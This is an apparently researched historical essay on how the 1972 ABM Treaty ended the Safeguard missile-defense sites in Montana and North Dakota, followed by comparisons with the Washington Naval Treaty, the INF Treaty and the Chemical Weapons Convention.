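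Article V forbade even the development and testing of systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. It also forbade launchers that could fire more than one interceptor at a time or reload rapidly. The parties could still develop fixed land-based systems at agreed test ranges, with up to 15 launchers. The treaty had no end date, but a party could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk.

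### Why both sides accepted

Washington's main aim was to limit Soviet missiles. On the day they signed the treaty, the two leaders also signed an interim agreement that froze the number of missile launchers on each side for five years. In June 1972, Kissinger gave members of Congress a separate reason to limit defenses. If both countries built national defenses, each would add missiles and warheads to get through the other's. MIRVs, which put several warheads on one missile, were ready for this purpose. The added warheads would then create pressure for more defenses.

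The Soviet government was the first to deploy a missile defense, around Moscow, but by the time talks began in November 1969 it wanted to avoid a race. Vladimir Semenov, its chief negotiator, said that even a thin defense could grow into one that made a first strike easier. His worry makes sense because a defense that could never stop a full attack might stop the few missiles the other side had left after a first strike. The CIA noted in August 1970 that the Soviets had cut back their plans for Moscow's defense, probably because they recognized that an attacker could overwhelm it or use up its interceptors. The treaty let them keep the defense they already had around Moscow.

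The agreement also required neither side to give up much that it had already built. The U.S. Army, in a history of the command that ran Safeguard, says that in many respects the treaty "validated the status quo". The treaty allowed each country two defended areas, and the terms for one fitted the Soviet site at Moscow while the terms for the other fitted the American site at Grand Forks. Neither country had begun building in its second area. In the letter of 10 June that submitted the treaty to Nixon, the State Department (1972) reviewed the systems already deployed or under construction and named only one that would have to be given up, the complex in Montana.

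### The stop order in Montana

Work at Malmstrom started in the spring of 1970, but a wage dispute delayed the main phase by 11 months, and the contractor, Peter Kiewit and Sons, could not begin until early 1972. When the treaty was signed, Malmstrom was about 10 percent complete and Grand Forks about 80 percent. According to *Safeguard Montana Complex (Malmstrom AFB)*, which draws on an Army Corps of Engineers history, crews at Malmstrom were working on the second level of the long-range radar's building and had poured only a little concrete for the other radar.

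On the day of the signing, Laird ordered the Army to stop construction at Malmstrom and every other site except Grand Forks, and to suspend all missile defense programs that the treaty prohibited. Work stopped that Saturday according to both accounts, although the Corps history dates the order itself to Saturday too. These official sources confirm the May 1972 date given by enthusiasts.

The treaty was not yet in force, but according to the State Department's letter, both governments understood that they should do nothing it would prohibit before ratification, unless one of them announced that it was not going ahead. Laird's order was therefore a suspension, and work could have resumed if the Senate had rejected the treaty. Construction ended permanently when the Corps of Engineers terminated the contracts on 5 October, two days after the treaty entered into force.

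This is strong evidence that the treaty ended the work. Laird gave the order pending the treaty's ratification and used the treaty's prohibitions to define what had to stop. The suspension also came one day after the treaty was signed, and the termination came two days after it entered into force. A budget cut or technical failure would be unlikely to match both dates by chance.

The order hurt Conrad, the nearest town, which had fewer than 3,000 people and had been expanding its schools and sewers for the project. A local newspaper described thousands of workers with nowhere to go and railroad cars standing loaded with reinforcing steel and parts for the Sprint site. Kiewit could move its supervisors to other projects but laid off its local hires. Unemployment in the county rose from 5.6 to 10.2 percent between May and June. Montana's extra unemployment benefits happened to end the day work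 stopped, because jobs at the site had helped bring the state's unemployment rate below the level required for them. About 600 people took federal money to move elsewhere for work.

Article VIII of the treaty required the parties to destroy or dismantle anything outside the permitted areas. In September 1973, the Corps awarded two contracts to clear the sites. The contractors cut away the steel for scrap, filled in the missile holes, spread topsoil over the foundations and sowed grass. They finished by July 1974, but the unfinished shell of the long-range radar is still there.

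### Why some accounts say 1974

The ABM Treaty stopped construction in Montana in 1972. It allowed each side two sites, but only one could be in a missile field, and the United States was building in two missile fields. Some histories mistakenly say that construction in Montana continued until 1974, when a protocol to the treaty cut each side from two sites to one. The mistake is easy to make because the number of sites the United States was building in 1972 matched the number the treaty allowed.

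The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol to the Treaty* (1974) gives the text of the protocol, in which the United States gave up its right to defend Washington and the Soviet Union gave up its right to defend a missile field. The protocol did not concern the Montana site. Nixon and Brezhnev signed it on 3 July 1974, and by that month contractors had finished covering the Montana site with grass.

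The protocol did not stop any construction in either country. It allowed each country to switch once to the other kind of site, so the United States could have dismantled Grand Forks and defended Washington instead. The protocol entered into force in May 1976, three months after the Army had ended the mission at Grand Forks.

### Would Congress have stopped the other sites?

There is unusually good evidence that the work in Montana was not about to end anyway. In April 1972, about six weeks before the signing, the American proposal would have let each side choose two missile fields, and the White House expected to keep both Safeguard sites. Laird suggested giving up Malmstrom, the Montana site, for one at Washington. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger) to President Nixon*, Kissinger advised keeping the existing proposal for now because "we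 would be allowed to complete Malmstrom". He estimated that stopping work there would waste about $100 million, after allowing for the radar components and interceptors that could be moved to Washington. Neither man proposed giving up Malmstrom without an agreement with Moscow.

Congress had not tried very hard to stop construction either. In August 1970, the Senate voted 62 to 33 against an amendment to remove funds for the two sites it had already approved (Voteview, *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 482*). If the Moscow summit had failed in 1972, construction would almost certainly have continued through that summer, although opinion could have changed since the vote, especially about a site that was late and only a tenth built. How much longer it would have continued is uncertain, because Congress later closed the finished site in North Dakota, and labor trouble had already pushed Montana's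 opening into 1976. The treaty may have brought the end forward by only a few years, though most of the building would have taken place in those years.

The case for crediting the treaty is much weaker for sites that were only planned. By 1970, according to Burr's documents, Congress would pay for only a few sites to defend missiles, and defending the wider population was no longer a serious goal. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), prepared by Kissinger's office and known from a transcript on a private website, goes further, saying that full Safeguard could not pass Congress "under any circumstances" and that a four-site version had support mainly as a bargaining chip. Kissinger's office prepared the notes to defend the agreements against critics, so it had a reason to make the American concession look small.

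The votes suggest that they exaggerated a little. In 1970, the administration asked for money to begin a third site, near Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri. A Senate amendment to strike $322.2 million for additional sites failed 47 to 52, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 91st Congress > Senate > Vote 483*. With a majority that thin, a third or fourth site was possible without a treaty, but twelve were unlikely.

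Washington provides a rough check on the treaty's effect, because the treaty allowed a site there and left the decision to Congress. In his order of 26 May, Laird told the Army to study how to build the site "on the fastest reasonable schedule". The Joint Chiefs also wanted it, but Congress provided no money and the administration quietly dropped the idea. The check is only rough because a Washington site may have seemed less worthwhile once the treaty ruled out a national system.

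| Planned sites | Progress by May 1972 | Status under the 1972 treaty | Likely outcome without the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Forks | About 80 percent complete | Allowed | Completed, as happened |
| Malmstrom | About 10 percent complete | Forbidden | Construction continues beyond 1972 |
| Washington, D.C. | Not begun | Allowed | Probably no money from Congress |
| Whiteman and Warren missile fields | Not begun | Forbidden | Uncertain |
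| Seven other sites | Not begun | Forbidden | Probably never funded |

These judgments assume that the talks took place and failed to produce a treaty. Without any prospect of talks, Safeguard's supporters would have lacked the argument that did most to keep them united after the technical doubts appeared. The Senate split evenly in 1969 even with that argument available, so a few changed votes could have ended the program before construction began in Montana. The prospect of talks may well have kept construction at the Malmstrom site going for two years before the treaty ended it.

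## Why Congress closed the missile defense site the treaty allowed

The United States closed its missile defense site near Grand Forks, North Dakota, in February 1976 because Congress would pay only for shutting it down. The ABM Treaty did not require the closure, since the Army had built the site with 100 interceptors, the most the treaty allowed. The treaty could still have caused the closure indirectly, if it kept the system too small to be worth running.

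### From the 1973 instruction to the shutdown

The Pentagon was planning to cut back the site two years before it opened. In the summer of 1973, Schlesinger instructed the Army to reduce operations during fiscal year 1977, which under the calendar then in use would begin on 1 July 1976. Lang also describes a decision memorandum of August 1973, possibly the same order, that limited Safeguard's funding and operation. Congress also cut the administration's fiscal year 1974 request for continuing work at Grand Forks from $402 million to $340 million, according to the U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Department of the Army Historical Summary, FY 1974* (1978).

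Accounts differ on whether the Army meant to scale back the site after mid-1976 or close it. Lang says the Army explored several ways to keep a reduced operation going. Schwartz says Army officials had already decided to shut the site on 1 July 1976. Bowen (2004), in *SAFEGUARD*, also describes a plan to stop after a year, long enough to gain experience for future systems. The House Appropriations Committee evidently understood the plan the same way, because it complained about the small benefit of running the site "for only a single year".

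The site began limited operation on 1 April 1975, with 28 Sprint and 8 Spartan missiles. Crews installed the last of the 100 interceptors in mid-September. Lang dates full operation to 28 September, three days ahead of schedule. The U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Department of the Army Historical Summary, FY 1976* (1977) says instead that the Army met its 1 October target to the day, but it probably recorded the planned date rather than the actual one.

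On 2 October the House voted to deactivate the system, which gave rise to a popular story that Safeguard worked for a single day. Gigafact's *Was North Dakota's Nekoma Pyramid ballistic missile defense site shut down* (2025) corrects the story but says the site ran for about six months after the vote, when it ran for a little over four. The site had at least some interceptors ready for 315 days and all of them for 135. It may not have been on alert for all of that time, because the radar that guided the interceptors went onto a 40-hour week in August 1975, according to *Safeguard History*, a timeline on a website about the complex.

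The Army carried on after the House vote, and on 23 October the general in charge of the program signed an operations plan, which Lang (2014) summarizes in *Safeguard Missile Defense Operations Plan Signed*. Under the plan, the site's two main purposes were to help protect part of the American missile force and to gain experience with a working system.

The Senate took up the question on 18 November. Senator Edward Kennedy offered an amendment that limited spending on the site, apart from its long-range radar, to "expeditious termination and deactivation", and the final act included it. The Historic American Engineering Record's *Phase-Out / Abandonment of the SRMSC* reports that the Senate also added $19 million for a transition, which the House had left out. (SRMSC stands for Stanley R. Mickelsen Safeguard Complex, the site's official name.) Congress gave the bill final approval on 27 January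 1976, and President Ford signed it on 9 February.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered the shutdown the next day. At 2:58 that afternoon, operators switched off the computers that ran the defense. One operator, Noel Laxdal, recalls in *MSR Deactivation* that the building went strangely silent and that he and his colleagues looked around, wondering whether somebody would change their mind.

Congress may have changed the closing date by only a few months. The House committee had recommended deactivating the site by 30 June 1976, the end of the fiscal year. If Schwartz is right about the Army's plan, the committee's date was one day from the Army's, and the final act brought the closure forward by less than five months. In that case, events in the Pentagon in 1973 must explain much of the closure, along with the votes of 1975.

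### The case for closing it

The House committee's main military reason for closing the site was the multiple warheads (MIRVs) on new Soviet missiles. The committee concluded that Safeguard's usefulness for protecting Minuteman missiles would be "essentially nullified in the future". It also pointed out that the system could not provide the protection the Army had designed it to give, partly because there was only one site.

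Bowen gives two reasons for the House's decision to close the site, high operating costs and limited effectiveness. Running it took more than 1,900 soldiers, civilians and contractors. According to the Historic American Engineering Record, the cost was too high to justify once the Soviet Union had MIRVs, and there was also some doubt about how a system that had worked only in tests would perform in a nuclear war.

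Supporters of the site answered that the country had already paid for it. In 1975, one critic of the closure accused Congress of "unilateral scrapping" of the only site the treaty allowed, to save some operating funds. Bowen puts the cost of building the site at $5.92 billion, and *MSR Deactivation* gives $5.7 billion spent since 1969.

No decision in 1975 could recover the money already spent, so that spending was not in itself a reason to keep the site open. A stronger argument for supporters was that, with the radars built and the missiles in the ground, running the site for another year would cost far less than building it had. Whether the site was worth running, even if it had not been worth building, depended on how much protection 100 interceptors could give.

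### How many missiles would use up 100 interceptors

An interceptor can be fired only once. If all 100 interceptors work and each destroys one warhead, the defense stops 100 warheads and the next one gets through. The number of missiles an attacker needs to use up the defense is 100 divided by the number of warheads per missile, rounded up.

In 1969 the Nixon administration worried most about the Soviet SS-9, which according to Bowen carried one 18-megaton warhead. The Soviet Union would have needed 100 of these missiles to use up the interceptors at Grand Forks. The other rows in the table use round figures for illustration, since missiles with MIRVs carried varying numbers of warheads.

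| Warheads on each missile | Missiles needed to use up 100 interceptors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 3 | 34 |
| 6 | 17 |
| 10 | 10 |

The real numbers could have been higher or lower. A Spartan's large warhead might have destroyed several Soviet warheads if they were close together above the atmosphere. But only 30 of the 100 interceptors were Spartans, and an attacker could have drawn some of them off with decoys. If the Army had fired two Sprints at each warhead to be safe, the 70 Sprints would have engaged only 35 warheads. All the interceptors also depended on a single Missile Site Radar for guidance, so an attacker could have disabled the defense by destroying that radar, without exhausting the interceptors.

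The site had enough interceptors for a small attack, such as an accidental launch of one missile or a handful of Chinese missiles aimed at the same part of the country. The Ronald Reagan Minuteman Missile State Historic Site's *How Safeguard would have worked, and would it have worked* (2025) calls it a "generally capable system", though it adds that by 1976 commercial computers could run twice as fast as Safeguard's. Bowen thinks the site might have coped with a limited attack and saved a few Minuteman silos in a large one. The committee judged the site against a large attack because the site's main job was to protect missiles that only the Soviet Union could threaten in large numbers.

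Cost also favored the attacker. Bowen's $5.92 billion, divided among 100 interceptors, comes to about $59 million each, including a share of the radars and computers. To offset one interceptor, the Soviet Union needed one more warhead, which it could put on a missile it was going to build anyway. The interim agreement signed alongside the ABM Treaty capped the number of Soviet missiles but, as Lang notes, not the number of warheads on each. The Soviet Union could therefore keep adding warheads after the United States had reached the treaty's limit on interceptors.

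### Did the treaty make the site not worth running?

The argument that the treaty indirectly caused the closure starts from that imbalance. Bowen writes that once Safeguard had shrunk from twelve sites to one, the Army quickly saw that a large attack would overwhelm the remaining site, and kept it only to gain experience. Supporters of Congress's decision argued at the time that one site was of doubtful value and that the treaty left no way to strengthen it. Without the treaty, the Army could have answered Soviet MIRVs by asking for more Sprints at Grand Forks or for a newer system it was already developing. The treaty allowed it to improve the technology but not to exceed the limit of 100.

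There is some direct evidence that the limit affected decisions in the Pentagon. In March 1974, Deputy Defense Secretary William Clements ordered a reorganization of the Army's missile defense work, which Lang attributes to both the treaty's limits and shortages of money. Bob Gamboa, an engineer for the contractor Western Electric who had been at the site since workers began digging, later said that the project ended "due to the SALT talks with the Russians" (the arms negotiations). His comment shows how people at the site understood the closure, but he was not in a position to know why Congress voted for it.

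However, MIRVs might also have defeated a much larger system. Bowen's figures for Sentinel, the plan that Safeguard replaced, add up to 700 interceptors (480 Spartans and 220 Sprints), including those at a site in Hawaii. By the simple arithmetic above, using them up would have taken 700 single-warhead missiles, but only 117 missiles with six warheads each. Seven times as many interceptors would have done little more than offset a sixfold increase in warheads per missile.

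Even that comparison overstates the larger system's strength, because its interceptors would have been spread across the country and the Soviet Union could have chosen where to attack. A Sprint could reach only about 25 miles from its launcher, so Sprints in Missouri could not have protected missile silos in North Dakota. Even Spartans, with a range of about 465 miles, could not have covered the whole country from one place. Building all twelve sites would have protected more areas without making each one proportionately harder to overwhelm.

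Bowen writes that twelve sites might have protected the North Dakota missiles from a massive strike, but also that a system able to defeat an all-out Soviet attack probably could not be built. Both could be true, since a defense can save some missiles without stopping the whole attack. But two years before the treaty, Nixon's science advisers had doubted even the more modest aim of protecting missiles.

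Congress was unlikely to pay for the twelve-site system, so it is the wrong comparison. Without the treaty, the Army would more plausibly have had two sites by the later 1970s, or perhaps three or four. A second site like Grand Forks would have doubled the number of interceptors, and the Soviet Union could have offset that by doubling the number of warheads on its missiles.

The treaty also meant that, after 1972, senators who had voted for Safeguard as a bargaining chip no longer had that reason to fund it. The Soviet Union had already accepted limits on defenses, and it knew that the United States could not expand beyond them. The site may still have had some bargaining value because talks on offensive weapons continued, and those who objected to closing it "unilaterally" had this in mind.

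### A changed Senate and an old opponent

In his University of North Dakota master's thesis, *The antiballistic missile system*, Harler (1992) concludes that Congress closed the site for several reasons, including technology, cost and arms control. He puts special emphasis on turnover in the Senate's membership and also finds a "slight-tinge" of partisan politics.

The emphasis on turnover is plausible because the Senate had split evenly over Safeguard in August 1969. Three elections followed before the vote of November 1975, and a few new senators opposed to Safeguard would have been enough to create a majority for closure, even if neither MIRVs nor the treaty had changed anyone's mind. The returning senators also had new facts to consider, so the new members may not have decided the matter, but an account of the closure based only on military reasoning is incomplete.

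Much of the opposition was older than the treaty, as Senator Kennedy's role shows. In January 1969, the Army held a public meeting in Reading, Massachusetts, on its plans to build part of Sentinel near Boston, and the audience shouted down the speakers. Former advisers to President Kennedy then urged the senator to join the opposition. He wrote to Defense Secretary Laird the next day, calling the system "technically deficient", badly located, too expensive and harmful to the prospects for an arms agreement. By 1975 an agreement existed, but he still wanted the system gone because his objections to its cost and technology had never depended on a treaty.

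The treaty probably did bring the closure forward. Without it, the Army would still have been finishing the Montana site in 1975, and the Pentagon would have had little reason to plan to run the Grand Forks site in North Dakota for only one year. Congress would have been voting on a program under construction in at least two states, which is harder to stop than one finished site that the Pentagon already plans to give up. Grand Forks therefore probably would not have closed in February 1976. But Soviet MIRVs and doubts about the technology would have remained, and more sites would have cost more to run, so Safeguard would probably have closed within several years anyway.

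The documents behind Schlesinger's 1973 instruction would be the best test of this judgment. The treaty deserves more of the credit if they show that he would have kept a larger system running, and less if they show that he thought MIRVs had made Safeguard obsolete at any size.

### What remained in North Dakota

The Army removed the interceptors by the end of June 1976. Helicopters carried the warhead sections to cargo planes, which took them to depots around the country. The main radar site and the remote Sprint sites went into caretaker status the following year.

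The nearby towns had prepared for the site to stay open longer. The Nation, a magazine, reported in 1975 that 1,500 people, about a third of Langdon's population, had jobs connected with the project. After the closure, Langdon lost 45 percent of its people, and school enrollment in the area fell by about half. The mayor of Langdon told a reporter, "We didn't ask them to come." One town had installed a new water system during the boom and could no longer afford anyone to read the meters.

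The treaty still applied to the empty site. In the 1980s, when the government was again studying missile defenses, the Army worried that any new facility nearby might count as a second site. Its experts drew up a plan to break up the radar faces and the tops of the silos thoroughly enough to convince a "reasonable observer" that nobody could use the place for missile defense. They estimated the cost at $15.6 million in 1989 dollars, but the Army never hired anyone to do the work.

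The Perimeter Acquisition Radar stayed in service because it was useful without the interceptors. Congress had exempted it from the shutdown. The Army modified it to warn of a missile attack and assess the attack's size, and engineers added software for tracking objects in space. The Air Force took over the radar on 1 October 1977. The radar still ran its original software in 2012, when a single box replaced 48 computer cabinets. The base is now Cavalier Space Force Station, and in March 2026 *Safeguard History* listed the radar among eight early-warning radars due for a major upgrade.

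## Treaties that ordered weapons to be destroyed

The ABM Treaty required the United States to demolish its unfinished missile defense site in Montana. Destroying weapons was the main purpose of three other treaties, and most of the weapons they covered were already in service. Britain, Japan and the United States scrapped battleships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its members to destroy their chemical weapons. Governments carried out the destruction required by all three treaties, though not always on time. Some of the weapons would have been scrapped anyway, so the treaties caused the destruction of only the rest.

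### What such a treaty has to specify

Governments first have to declare exactly which weapons they have. They then agree on what counts as destroyed, because a ship without guns can get new ones. They set dates so that one side doesn't finish disarming when the other has hardly begun, and each side needs a way to check that the other has destroyed its weapons. The treaty also has to ban replacements, or a government could scrap its old weapons and spend the savings on better ones. A treaty under which states surrendered or destroyed AI chips would need the same steps.

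*Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), in Foreign Relations of the United States, reproduces the naval treaty's detailed rules for scrapping ships. A navy could sink a ship, break it up or turn it into a target. Within six months of the treaty's entry into force, the navy had to remove the guns, ammunition, range-finders and wireless sets, along with either the main engines or the side armor and conning tower. The stripped ship could not fight, but a shipyard might still restore it, so the navy had to finish scrapping it within 18 months.

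| | Washington, 1922 | INF, 1987 | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| What governments listed | Battleships and battlecruisers, by name | Missiles, by type and number | Stockpiles of chemical weapons |
| Deadline for destruction | 18 months | 18 months or three years, depending on range | Ten years, later extended |
| Who checked | No inspectors | Inspectors from the other side | An international organization |
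| Replacements | None for about ten years, with exceptions | Banned | Banned |

### The fleets of 1922

After the First World War, Britain, Japan and the United States were competing to build capital ships (battleships and the faster, more lightly armored battlecruisers). The American program of 1916 called for sixteen. By November 1921 the navy had completed one and was building the other fifteen.

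On 12 November 1921 the secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that countries stop building large warships. The delegates had expected a speech of welcome, but he read out the names of the ships each country should give up (Harding and Hughes, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1921). The United States would scrap fifteen older ships and all fifteen of its new ones. It had already spent more than $330 million on the new ships, and some were over 80 percent complete. The Spectator (1921) put the total for the thirty ships at 845,740 tons.

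The final treaty was slightly less strict. Japan kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had wanted to scrap, and gave up the older *Settsu*. The United States could finish two of its fifteen ships, and Britain could build two new ones of up to 35,000 tons each. Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (1924), published the treaty's tables in full. They list the ships each navy had to scrap at once.

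| Navy | Older ships to scrap | New ships to give up | Ships it could keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 13 under construction | 18 |
| Britain | 20 | 4 under construction or planned | 22 |
| Japan | 10 | 6 under construction or with material assembled, and 8 only planned | 10 |

The three navies therefore gave up 45 older ships and 31 new ones, though four of the new hulls became aircraft carriers. The United States was to scrap two more old ships, and Britain four more, once each had finished the new ships it was allowed. France and Italy did not have to scrap any ships until the 1930s.

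The scrapping began before the treaty took effect in August 1923. That March, Leo Amery, the minister in charge of the British navy, told Parliament that Britain had made 18 ships unfit for war and sold 17 of them for breaking up (Hansard, 1923). He said that the United States had stopped work on 11 unfinished ships and had sold or dismantled seven old ones, and that Japan had stopped work on two and removed the guns from five.

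No country had the right to inspect another's shipyards, so critics could claim that the other side was cheating. In 1924 an American, William B. Shearer, sued unsuccessfully to stop the US Navy from destroying the unfinished battleship *Washington*. He argued that only the United States had done its scrapping and that Britain still had 711,000 tons of capital ships. The naval correspondent of the London *Times* answered him in an article reprinted in Papers Past's *Battleship Strength*. The correspondent wrote that a published parliamentary paper listed 580,450 tons, exactly the figure in the treaty, and that the last British ship due for scrapping would be sunk within weeks.

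That exchange was possible because battleships are easy to count. Each of the two new British ships was expected to take three years to build, on the Tyne and the Mersey, and a navy couldn't have kept an extra one secret for long. Hughes left naval aircraft out of his proposal, however, because builders could easily adapt commercial aircraft for naval use and he did not think a limit was practicable.

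### Would the navies have scrapped the ships anyway?

All three governments wanted to save money. The historian John Maurer reports in *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, published in The National Interest, that Japan's naval budget rose more than fivefold between 1915 and 1921, to almost a third of all government spending. The navy minister, Admiral Katō, wanted the new ships but said he was at his wit's end over how to pay for them. Britain's economy shrank by 9.7 percent in 1921, and newspapers that normally supported the navy demanded cuts. In the United States, Congress voted overwhelmingly for a resolution by Senator William Borah calling for a conference to reduce naval spending.

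But a shortage of money doesn't explain why a government would break up a ship that is more than 80 percent complete, when little of it is left to pay for. President Harding didn't intend to stop alone. He felt strongly about building the six American battlecruisers, and a month before the conference he told a journalist off the record what would happen if the other powers refused: "if it's a race, then the United States is going to go to it". Maurer thinks a refusal would have helped Harding push the program through Congress. Borah's resolution also called for a joint reduction, so it is weak evidence that Congress would have stopped building while Japan and Britain continued.

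Hughes said that each country's program was a reason for the next country's, and that no navy could be expected to make the sacrifice alone. Saving money gave every government a motive to stop, and the treaty removed the danger of stopping alone. Both were causes under the counterfactual test. The governments would have had little reason to sign without the pressure on budgets, and they would probably have kept building, though more slowly, if there had been no agreement.

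The answer also varies by ship. The American ships closest to completion would very likely have joined the fleet. Japan's eight planned ships were the least likely to, because Katō already doubted that the country could afford its program. The four British ships were in between, because Prime Minister Lloyd George was ready in principle to compete with the Americans but thought the age of the capital ship was over.

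Many of the older ships had little value left. Hughes noted in his proposal that Britain had already scrapped some of the ships on his list, and Amery said the first seven ships the Americans disposed of were obsolete. But nine of the twenty British ships on the list were less than ten years old, and the treaty treated twenty years as a capital ship's normal life. Britain might have retired some of these nine early anyway to save on crews and fuel, but probably not all of them within three years.

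The sacrifice also had to look fair. Hughes proposed to keep the fleets in their existing proportions, counting the work already done on unfinished ships. The treaty's long-term limits were 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 315,000 for Japan, or 60 percent of the American figure. Japan's naval planners wanted at least 70 percent. Katō accepted 60 in return for a promise that Britain and the United States would not fortify their bases in the western Pacific. According to The National Interest, Hughes agreed because he thought Congress would never pay to fortify them in peacetime. To stop Japan's warship construction, he therefore gave up fortifications that the United States was unlikely to build anyway.

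### Carriers, cruisers and the end of the naval system

The treaty let each country convert two capital ships that it would otherwise have to scrap into aircraft carriers, "in order to effect economy". The American battlecruisers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* entered service as carriers in 1927. Japan converted the *Akagi*, a battlecruiser, and the *Kaga*, a battleship, and from 1924 Britain converted two light battlecruisers, *Courageous* and *Glorious*. Somogyi and Blanton (2022) explain in *The Washington Naval Treaty* that the limits encouraged navies to build carriers because they had used up most of their battleship allowance and hardly any of their carrier allowance. The treaty ended the battlecruiser program, but some of its hulls became carriers, which later proved more powerful. In 1941 Japanese aircraft attacking Pearl Harbor mainly struck battleships that the treaty had regulated.

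The treaty left a bigger gap in its limits on cruisers. Hughes had proposed limiting each navy's total tonnage of cruisers and destroyers (450,000 tons for the United States), but the final treaty limited only the individual ship, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Navies could build any number of cruisers within those limits. *Treaty Cruiser*, an article on the website GlobalSecurity, explains why navies came to treat the maximum size as a minimum too. The US Navy had been designing cruisers of that size for two years and had decided that anything smaller was hardly worth building for the distances of the Pacific. Once one navy built to the limit, a rival with smaller cruisers was at a disadvantage, so navies began to compete in cruisers instead of battleships.

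A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to close the gap, but the London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed it for a few years. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* gives the limits for heavy cruisers as 180,000 tons for the United States, 146,800 for Britain and 108,400 for Japan. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* reproduces the treaty's text, in which the parties also agreed not to start any replacement battleships before the end of 1936. This extended the original pause in battleship building, which was due to end in 1931, to about fifteen years.

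The Washington treaty was to run until 31 December 1936 and continue after that unless a party gave two years' notice. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936. Britain, France and the United States had by then signed a weaker successor. Davis (1936), who headed the American delegation, told senators in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* that Japan and Italy had not signed the new treaty and that it did not reduce anyone's total tonnage.

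The naval treaty system ended mainly because the people who valued the money it saved lost control in Tokyo. Takahashi Korekiyo, who was prime minister when Japan signed the 1922 treaty, had welcomed it as a way to cut military spending. He was finance minister again in the 1930s and was still opposing the navy's demands when rebellious soldiers murdered him in February 1936. The navy then built the Yamato class, the most powerful battleships afloat, and kept their guns and armor secret. Japan could no more afford a naval race in 1936 than in 1921, but its leaders no longer treated the cost as a reason to stop.

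### Destroying missiles in front of inspectors

The INF Treaty covered ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, whether nuclear or conventional, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017). Similar missiles on ships and aircraft remained legal. Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty in December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988. The two sides had 18 months to destroy the missiles with ranges up to about 1,000 kilometers and three years to destroy the others.

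By May 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles. FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, breaks down the total by type.

| Soviet missiles | Destroyed | American missiles | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-12 | 718 | Ground-launched cruise missile | 443 |
| SS-20 | 654 | Pershing II | 234 |
| SS-23 | 239 | Pershing IA | 169 |
| SS-4 | 149 | | |
| SSC-X-4 | 80 | | |
| SS-5 | 6 | | |
| **Total** | **1,846** | **Total** | **846** |

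The Soviet Union therefore gave up 1,000 more missiles than the United States. Hughes had asked each navy to make cuts in proportion to its strength, but the two sides accepted very unequal cuts because both ended at zero. A ban is also easier to verify than a limit. If each side may keep 200 missiles, an inspector who finds one must know how many others exist to tell whether the limit has been broken, whereas under a ban a single missile is a violation.

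Missiles can be counted, like ships, but they are much easier to hide. An SS-20, for example, traveled on a vehicle and could leave its base. The INF Treaty therefore gave each side five kinds of inspection on the other's territory. Baseline inspections checked the original lists, elimination inspections observed the destruction, and closeout inspections confirmed that a base had stopped handling the missiles. Each side could also make a fixed number of short-notice visits a year, 20 at first, and could keep inspectors permanently outside a missile plant. By June 1994 the Americans had carried out 749 inspections, and the Soviets and later the Russians had carried out 554.

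The right to inspect lasted 13 years, including ten after the last missile was destroyed. Governments could still build new missiles, so the later inspections served mainly to enforce the ban on replacements. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, quotes an American official who called the system one of "unparalleled intrusiveness".

According to a history of the inspections also published by FAS, the Soviets blew up their first SS-20 at the Kapustin Yar test range on 22 July 1988, seven weeks after the treaty took effect. They had to destroy their 957 shorter-range missiles within 18 months, or about 53 a month, and American inspectors observed every elimination. Soviet crews mostly used explosives, while the Americans fired the rocket motors on the ground. The Soviets destroyed the last SS-20s on 12 May 1991 and the last launchers on 28 May, four days before the deadline.

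This close match between the work and the treaty's dates is good evidence that the treaty set the pace. It is less clear how long the missiles would have lasted without the treaty. The SS-4 and SS-5 were 1950s designs that the Soviet Union would have retired before long, but the SS-20 was a modern mobile missile with three warheads. The Soviet Union had tested the SSC-X-4 cruise missile but not yet deployed it, so the treaty ended that program just before it would have produced a working force.

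The SS-23 is the most informative case. Moscow disputed that the missile's range reached 500 kilometers, the minimum the treaty covered, but gave it up anyway. It destroyed all 239 missiles in the treaty's second year, finishing on 27 October 1989, a month before the deadline. If the Soviet government had been planning to retire the SS-23, it would have had no reason to argue about its range. The treaty almost certainly caused the missiles' destruction, though only because Gorbachev wanted an agreement enough to overrule the objection about range.

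The Soviet Union broke up seven months after the last eliminations. Without the treaty, Russia would have inherited hundreds of SS-20s with very little money to maintain them, and it might have retired many of them during the 1990s. In that case, the treaty eliminated them several years earlier. It also eliminated the American missiles, which the United States was under no such financial pressure to retire. The ban on new missiles held until 2019, when the United States withdrew over accusations of Russian violations.

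### A stockpile already due for destruction

Unlike the two earlier treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention ordered the United States to destroy weapons it had already begun destroying. Congress required the destruction of the chemical stockpile in 1985, as part of the defense authorization for the 1986 fiscal year, though the U.S. Department of Defense dates the requirement to 1986. The department reports that the work started in 1990, seven years before the convention entered into force in 1997.

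The United States declared nearly 30,000 metric tons of chemical weapons at nine sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*, and had ten years to destroy them, a deadline it missed by 16 years. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention, extended the deadline repeatedly, finally to 30 September 2023. Workers at the Blue Grass depot in Kentucky destroyed the last weapon, a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin, on 7 July 2023.

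That day, OPCW (2023) confirmed that its members had irreversibly destroyed every stockpile they had declared, a total of 72,304 metric tons since 1997. The total excludes any undeclared weapons, because inspectors can watch the destruction only of weapons that a government admits to having.

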